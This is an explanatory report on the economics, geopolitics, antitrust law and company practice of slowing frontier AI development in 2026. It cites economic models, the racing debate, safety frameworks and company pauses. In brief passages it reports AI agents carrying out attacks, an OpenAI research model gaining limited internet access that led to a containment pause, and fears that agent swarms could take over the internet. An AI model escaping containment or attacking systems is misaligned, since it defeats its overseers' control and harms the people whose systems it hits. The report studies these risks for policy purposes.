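*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that raises yearly growth in consumption to 10% but brings a constant risk of extinction for as long as it runs. In this model, society should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value today is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, society should run the AI until the value reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, the threshold is 5, which today's value already exceeds, so society should stop at once.

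How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, a rise of 57% is enough, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% total risk of extinction.

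Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting for AI that permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%:

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and AI halves mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth is worth little extra risk, because people who already have a great deal gain little from more. Longer life doesn't lose its value in this way. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth, and clinical trials may hold AI back in medicine.

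Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones almost stops discounting the future, the risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

These cutoffs apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. They don't mean that society should accept a 29% risk if it could wait a year and face a 20% risk instead. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and only then apply the cutoffs.

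### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Time can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry chooses when to switch to a new technology that may prove harmful, and some industries will be unable to switch back. The longer the technology goes without a disaster, the safer it seems, so the safest industries should adopt it first and the others later.

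In one example, there is a 20% chance that a new technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

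In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Waiting also loses less of the total benefit when the technology improves faster, because it improves whether or not anyone uses it and more of the benefit lies in the distant future. With a 4% discount rate, delaying adoption by a year loses about 1.4% of the technology's total value if it improves by 2.6% a year, but only 0.2% if it improves by 3.8%.

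The model therefore supports spreading AI slowly through the economy. It gives much weaker support for slowing frontier research, which would delay the improvement itself. It also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, a few early trials may be worth the risk.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, the regulator knows less than the developer, and the developer cares less about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator does best in the worst case with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The cap works despite the regulator's ignorance because the developer is more eager to scale up than the regulator, so if the developer chooses to go slower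 than the limit, it probably has a good reason.

### When slower is more dangerous

A slowdown could also prolong a dangerous period. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If the world must pass through a dangerous stage to reach a safe one, moving faster lowers the total risk. A stage with a 0.5% yearly risk carries a total risk of 22% if it lasts 50 years and 12% if it lasts 25. If the world never leaves that stage, catastrophe is eventually certain.

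Growth can also make the later stages safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about speeding up all technology together, including the technology that protects people. They give an example in which protective measures improve on their own schedule, however fast dangerous technology advances. In that case, speeding up the dangerous technology can turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Advocates of pacing think frontier AI roughly fits this example. A slowdown that lets safety research continue is therefore compatible with the argument, but a freeze on both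 AI and safety research would be much harder to defend.

### What regulation has cost elsewhere

All these models assume that a slowdown goes as planned. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the United States prepare for pacing, but leaves open whether its benefits outweigh its downsides, partly because governments may regulate badly. Studies of other industries give some idea of the losses that regulation can cause.

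*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the European Union's data protection law took effect, about a third of the available apps left the market, and the entry of new apps fell by half. The paper used a model of the market to estimate that the law would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, because some of the missing apps would have become popular. Other changes in the app market at the same time could have affected the comparison.

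*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies French companies, which face many extra labour regulations once they have 50 employees. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below this threshold, where growing would bring them under the rules. The researchers estimate that the regulations reduce innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4%, though they find the loss in incremental inventions and not in radical ones.

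Drug approval is a closer parallel, because regulators keep a product off the market until its maker has tested it. From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration review their applications faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years.

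Rules can also redirect innovation. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies covered by the European carbon market with similar companies outside it. The market raised low-carbon innovation among the covered companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patenting. Rules that build trust can increase adoption too. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing* (Miller and Tucker, 2018) found that more Americans took genetic tests in states that gave them control over who else saw the results. Laws that only required telling patients about the privacy risks reduced testing.

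The European Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act that a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, that is 5 to 9% of the system's cost. These forecasts are for ordinary products such as recruitment software, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model.

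For a frontier developer, the weeks lost to testing probably matter more than the fees. Under the earlier break-even assumptions, a four-week delay is worthwhile if testing cuts a 10% risk of catastrophe by at least 0.14 percentage points at a 2% discount rate, or 0.35 points at 5%. A test with even a small chance of finding a fatal flaw would meet that threshold if the developer then fixed the flaw.

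The app study probably overstates how much safety rules would affect frontier developers, which are few and rich and would not leave the market over compliance costs. It is a better guide to what would happen if the same rules applied to thousands of small companies that build products on frontier models. The French study is more directly relevant, since a rule that applied only above a certain amount of training compute would give developers a reason to stay just below it.

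The drug study is the hardest to apply to AI. It shows that delay can kill more people than haste, and that deaths from delay are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients an earlier approval would have saved. But a regulator can withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some patients, whereas there may be no way to withdraw an AI system once developers lose control of it. No study of past regulation has measured the value of preventing such a loss of control.

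## Who gains if only some developers slow down?

If all developers slowed down together, their ranking would stay much the same, but a slowdown that binds only some of them would help the rest. Many objections to pacing are about who would benefit. President Trump's concern is China. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States was ahead in AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*, which has the same title as the employees' letter. Critics of the AI industry worry more that the leading companies would gain.

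### Would China take the lead?

The case against an American slowdown assumes that China is close behind, that it would keep up its pace while the United States slowed, that the lead matters a great deal, and that China would race whatever the United States did.

China seems to be close behind. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by 4 to 6. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites this testimony and an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Amodei hopes pacing would buy an extra year or two. A country with a five-month lead cannot stop for a year and stay ahead unless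 its followers slow down too.

Lifland and colleagues claim that an American slowdown would also slow China. This depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its pace. If none of China's progress comes from American work, China keeps its pace, gains half a month every month, and draws level after a year. If half does, its pace falls by a quarter and drawing level takes two years. If all of it does, China's pace also halves and the gap never closes.

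Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress comes from copying American models, but the share is probably not small. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed evidence of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model in developing Kimi K3. However, the accusers all have reasons to stress copying. Copying helps a follower less as it gets closer, since it can't copy abilities the leader lacks. China might therefore nearly catch up during an American slowdown and then find it much harder to pull ahead.

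Releasing models more slowly could even widen the American lead. Just Security suggests that companies might at first offer new models only to trusted partners, which would keep Chinese companies from distilling them for a while. This would work only if every American company with a comparable model did the same, because Chinese companies need access to only one such model. Customers would wait longer, but frontier research could continue at full speed.

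The value of the lead is harder to judge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country may need a very large lead to dominate all others, whereas supporters of racing often assume that it only needs to reach sufficiently advanced AI first. If AI improves in many steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A large lead is also hard to keep, since a rival can steal the model weights or sabotage the data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

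Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in capability and could defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival that believed both would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The state that built the system would also have the most to fear from losing control of it. The race is therefore very dangerous under the same assumptions that make winning it so attractive.

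This is a good reply to people who expect total victory, but a smaller advantage can matter too. A few months' lead in finding software vulnerabilities gives defenders time to patch them, so losing that lead would be a real drawback of slowing down alone. The lead would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research, because each month would then bring more progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such rapid progress would make it more likely that no country stayed in control of its AI.

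### Would China race anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma between two states. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They then lower the payoff for both racing to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because victory may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

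This is true only in the strict sense. With these numbers, a state that races does just as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back (3 in both cases), and better if its rival races (1 instead of 0). Restraint is the better choice only if it makes the rival more likely to hold back, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it does. If there is a 50% chance that China would hold back even if the United States raced, racing scores 2 on average, and American restraint scores more only if it raises that chance above 67%. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the argument still depends on one state having a good deal of influence over the other.

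Katzke and Futerman's argument depends less on influence, because they think each state would prefer mutual restraint even to being the only one racing. Each would then hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. They call this a trust dilemma and propose verification as the solution.

The evidence about China's intentions is thin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI. They also warn that an American race could persuade China to start racing too. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world,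 so Guo may have been objecting to that claim more than to limits on AI, though he did not offer to accept any limits.

Some American sceptics have the opposite worry, that China would welcome limits because they would hold back the leader while China caught up. China probably would gain this way, since any cap near the present frontier gives followers time to reach it. That is a reason to check China's compliance, but it isn't evidence that China would cheat, because an honest follower would gain as much as a dishonest one.

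### Would the leading companies profit?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its competitors to adopt tests and audits that it already uses. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Some officials are suspicious too, as the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates. (A moat, in business, is whatever keeps competitors out.)

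Pacing could protect leading companies in two ways. If they agree to improve their products more slowly, each can spend less on keeping up with the others. If the rules require expensive safety work, small companies find it harder to compete. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $100 million.

A cap on capabilities could also hurt the leaders. A company that charges more because its model is the best would lose that advantage as others reached the cap, and then have to compete on price. Lifland and colleagues propose, as one option, requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. This would increase the supply of existing products, whereas a cartel restricts supply.

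The companies' self-interest doesn't show that their fears are false, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger of a disaster makes a common rule profitable. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. He mainly objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. He notes that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas evaluators whom a company invites may depend on it for access and hope to work there later. His argument supports public enforcement, which is compatible with slowing down.

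### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Suppose companies A and B sell the two best coding agents and agree to release nothing new for a year. Customers lose the better products that competition would have brought them, and neither company has to worry that the other will take its business. Customers lose just as much if the companies made the agreement because they feared a catastrophe.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, which means they don't consider the justification. A pause is in form an agreement to limit output, so Felstead thinks a court might find it illegal per se.

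Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry cannot defend itself by arguing otherwise. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient when an agreement addresses catastrophic risks to people outside the market. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

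The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

- If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies promise each other to pause, the risk is highest.

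The promises, notifications and penalties that make a pause credible also help to prove that an agreement exists. Verification adds to the problem, because A can check B's pause only by learning what B plans to train. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) told the federal agencies that competitors' exchanges of future output and innovation plans should remain highly suspect. An independent auditor can help by telling A whether B has complied without revealing B's plans.

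Sharing a warning about a security flaw is much safer under antitrust law, since it doesn't limit what anyone sells. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Still, they have been cautious. Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, because of antitrust concerns.

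On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that these companies made such an agreement.

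### What protection do the companies have?

Developers had little antitrust guidance on working together by late 2026. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The agencies asked for views on new guidance in February 2026 (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026), but by August they had issued none on AI security. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, and neither stops customers or state governments from suing.

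The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would go much further. It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce them. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, dangerous self-improvement, and theft or hostile use by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Before a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department of the specific risk and the scope of the delay, but they would not need its approval.

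Just Security's article, written by people who advised the bill's sponsors, supports the bill. Google also supports it, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). The article compares the bill to a 2015 law that protected companies sharing information about cyberattacks. But the 2015 law is a precedent for only part of the proposal, because sharing a warning is different from withholding a product from customers.

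The exemption might also protect less than it seems to. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. This could be difficult if the pause also made them richer. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing raised the value of each company from 4 to 5, and a plaintiff could argue that this gain was a second purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, and might use this power against a slowdown that he or she thought would help China.

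The bill would keep the companies' notices secret from the public. That would protect details that an attacker might exploit, but customers might not learn that the companies had agreed to delay a product they were waiting for.

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In November, experts were still arguing about whether there should be one at all. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition.

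An American exemption would not solve the antitrust problem in Europe, where companies have no equivalent body to ask for a waiver, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models reach specified capabilities. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The law would also answer part of Karpf's objection, because the government would set the limits.

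### What about small and open-weight developers?

Lawmakers can avoid burdening small companies by applying safety rules only to frontier developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a federal bill that does this, with transparency and incident-reporting duties similar to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The bill would also require frontier developers to undergo independent audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection that these audits could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets, but the bill would not require audits of start-ups far below the frontier.

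An exemption for small developers is safe only while their models are much less capable than the ones the rule covers. Suppose a rule covers training runs above a fixed amount of compute, and better methods halve the compute needed for any given capability each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained right at the threshold using a quarter of the compute, and the rule would not apply. Regulators could instead set the threshold by capability, but then someone would have to test small developers' models to find out which ones it covers. Screening every developer's models with a cheap test, and fully auditing only those that show dangerous abilities, would reduce this burden.

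Small developers also miss some of the benefits of cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members, and a small company is less able to pay lawyers to decide what it may tell a competitor.

Open-weight models leave a larger safety gap. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use its model and block dangerous requests. Once a company publishes its weights, users can run the model on their own computers without this monitoring and cheaply train away its refusals. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, rules that apply only to closed models will keep new hacking abilities from attackers for only about that long.

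A pause by the leading closed developers would help open-weight developers commercially, because customers could soon get a free model almost as good as the paid ones. It would also limit what open-weight developers could copy. The effect on safety depends largely on when the pause begins. Pausing before the leading models have a dangerous ability may also delay its arrival in open-weight models, but if the leading models already have it, open-weight models may still acquire it during the pause.

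## What have companies and governments agreed, and has it slowed them?

By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had endorsed pacing, and six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump. Neither step required any company to slow down, but OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work, mostly for days or weeks.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies refused. No company paused, and no government imposed a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, according to Grech's *Dario Is Right*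 (2026), and founded the AI company xAI the same year.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had no good use for the time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of more capable ones, though he thinks today's models are well worth studying. His point is reasonable for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. But the 2023 signatories also wanted to use the six months to set up shared safety protocols, outside audits and government oversight. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees three years later, says the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing. Work on some of those tools could have begun in 2023.

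### Promises to hold back a model

The companies wrote safety frameworks instead of pausing. In a typical framework, a company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model with that capability needs. It tests new models for the capability and holds back any that have it until the safeguards are ready. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks like this and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

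Each company chooses the thresholds in its own framework, usually runs the tests, and decides whether its model has passed. It can also rewrite the framework, and Anthropic has loosened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* this way. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, and envisaged relaxing the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. By October 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, says the third version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. He also objects to a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules about models the company uses in-house. Mowshowitz (2026), summarising the exchange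 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

Other companies made their promises conditional too. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

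Companies may have written these escape clauses in good faith. In the earlier example with two companies, neither would sensibly promise to keep pacing itself regardless of what its rival did, and the threat to speed up again kept the rival pacing too. But a threat deters a rival only if the rival knows what would trigger it, and these clauses leave that to the company's own judgement. They also mean that a release by the most careless developer could give every other company a reason to lower its own safeguards.

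### From the employees' letter to a proposed speed limit

The signatories of the July 2026 letter, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked for tools that would give the world the option of slowing down later. This was less than the 2023 signatories had asked for, and an executive could sign without agreeing to delay anything.

On 12 September Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. His plan had three steps:

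- Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

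Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attacks by OpenAI's agents had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit independent evaluators as well. Musk replied, "Dario is right." *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the essay, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, disagreed. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called the concern behind it a "sick conspiracy".

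Anthropic, Amodei's company, was slower to put pacing into a bill. In October someone leaked a draft federal AI law that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some ideas partly because those in the pacing essay were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept a bad compromise.

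On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it in-house, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or in-house use.
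- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the most original of these. Amodei aims it at "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. A ban would have to distinguish this from the ordinary help AI has given its developers for years. A waiting period avoids some of that difficulty, but someone must still decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

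Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, likes the waiting period but would replace the capability thresholds with caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. A regulator can count compute, but deciding whether safety has kept up with capability takes judgement, and Lifland expects people to dispute such judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

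### What governments have agreed

On 29 September, two weeks after Trump dismissed the case for pacing, he and six companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including audits by their own staff and by outsiders.

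*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering turning the accord into regulation.

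None of the promised controls is itself a limit on speed, though audits could slow a company a little if it had to wait for the results. Audits could also make a later speed limit easier to check, because the auditor would already know the company's systems.

The United States and China have agreed on less. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an AI agent escaped its developer and attacked computers in the other country, the developer's government could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a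 new front*.

Britain has proposed an agreement but has not yet secured one. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. How much the compact would slow AI depends on what counts as human oversight. It could slow self-improvement a great deal if staff had to understand each new model before using it to build the next, but would hardly slow it if a manager only had to approve each training run.

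### What the companies stopped

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by trial and reward. Axios reported this in an article about the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules.

Between 20 September and 1 October, OpenAI paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post by the company, describes the new precautions. Frontier training has resumed without any live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Staff must review a model before it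 moves from research to in-house use, and again before release.

OpenAI's September pause shows that a frontier developer can stop training for 11 days without a promise from its rivals. But the pause was closer to a repair than to pacing, since OpenAI resumed training once it had changed its containment.

Anthropic's measures of 30 November come closer to pacing. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It will extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it immediately. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already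 moved. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts at misuse. The pause keeps new models from most customers, and from anyone who would distil or misuse them, but only the 14-day wait stops Anthropic from using them to build better ones.

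### How much delay do these promises buy?

Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of both periods, assuming that a company applied them to every improvement from January 2027:

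| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. A waiting period delays research by less than its full length because research continues with the older model. Suppose researchers are twice as productive with the old model as they are unaided, and three times as productive with the new one. In a 14-day wait, they do 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 42. The missing 14 days' worth takes just under five days with the new model, so each wait delays them by about five days.

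In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, but on the numbers above they would delay progress by only 28 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, and says the driver should stop.

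In Lifland's model, the delay to pretraining has an even smaller effect. It sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the six weeks, so the training run can start with better methods. Amodei nevertheless calls a six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). His view is reasonable, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Anthropic could lose much of its lead in six weeks. A delay can therefore weaken one company's position considerably while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

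How much a delay improves safety depends on what researchers do with the time. Gan guesses that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of later risk. At that rate, a two-week delay would remove about 4% of the risk and a two-month delay about 16%. The waiting period may reduce risk somewhat more, because safety researchers get the new model before their colleagues who work on capabilities.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than America's lead over China and so probably requires an international agreement. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Both periods are much longer than the 14-day wait.

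### Has AI development slowed?

The public record for autumn 2026 shows no slowdown across the industry. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, two months after Hassabis backed pacing. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. METR calculated that OpenAI's base models, measured by how well they predict unseen text, had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

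But neither fact shows that the promises failed. Developers had probably started training many of the autumn's models before Amodei's first essay, so a decision in September to train more slowly might not affect releases until 2027. METR's comparison also covers months before the promises, so an average over the whole year could obscure a change in October.

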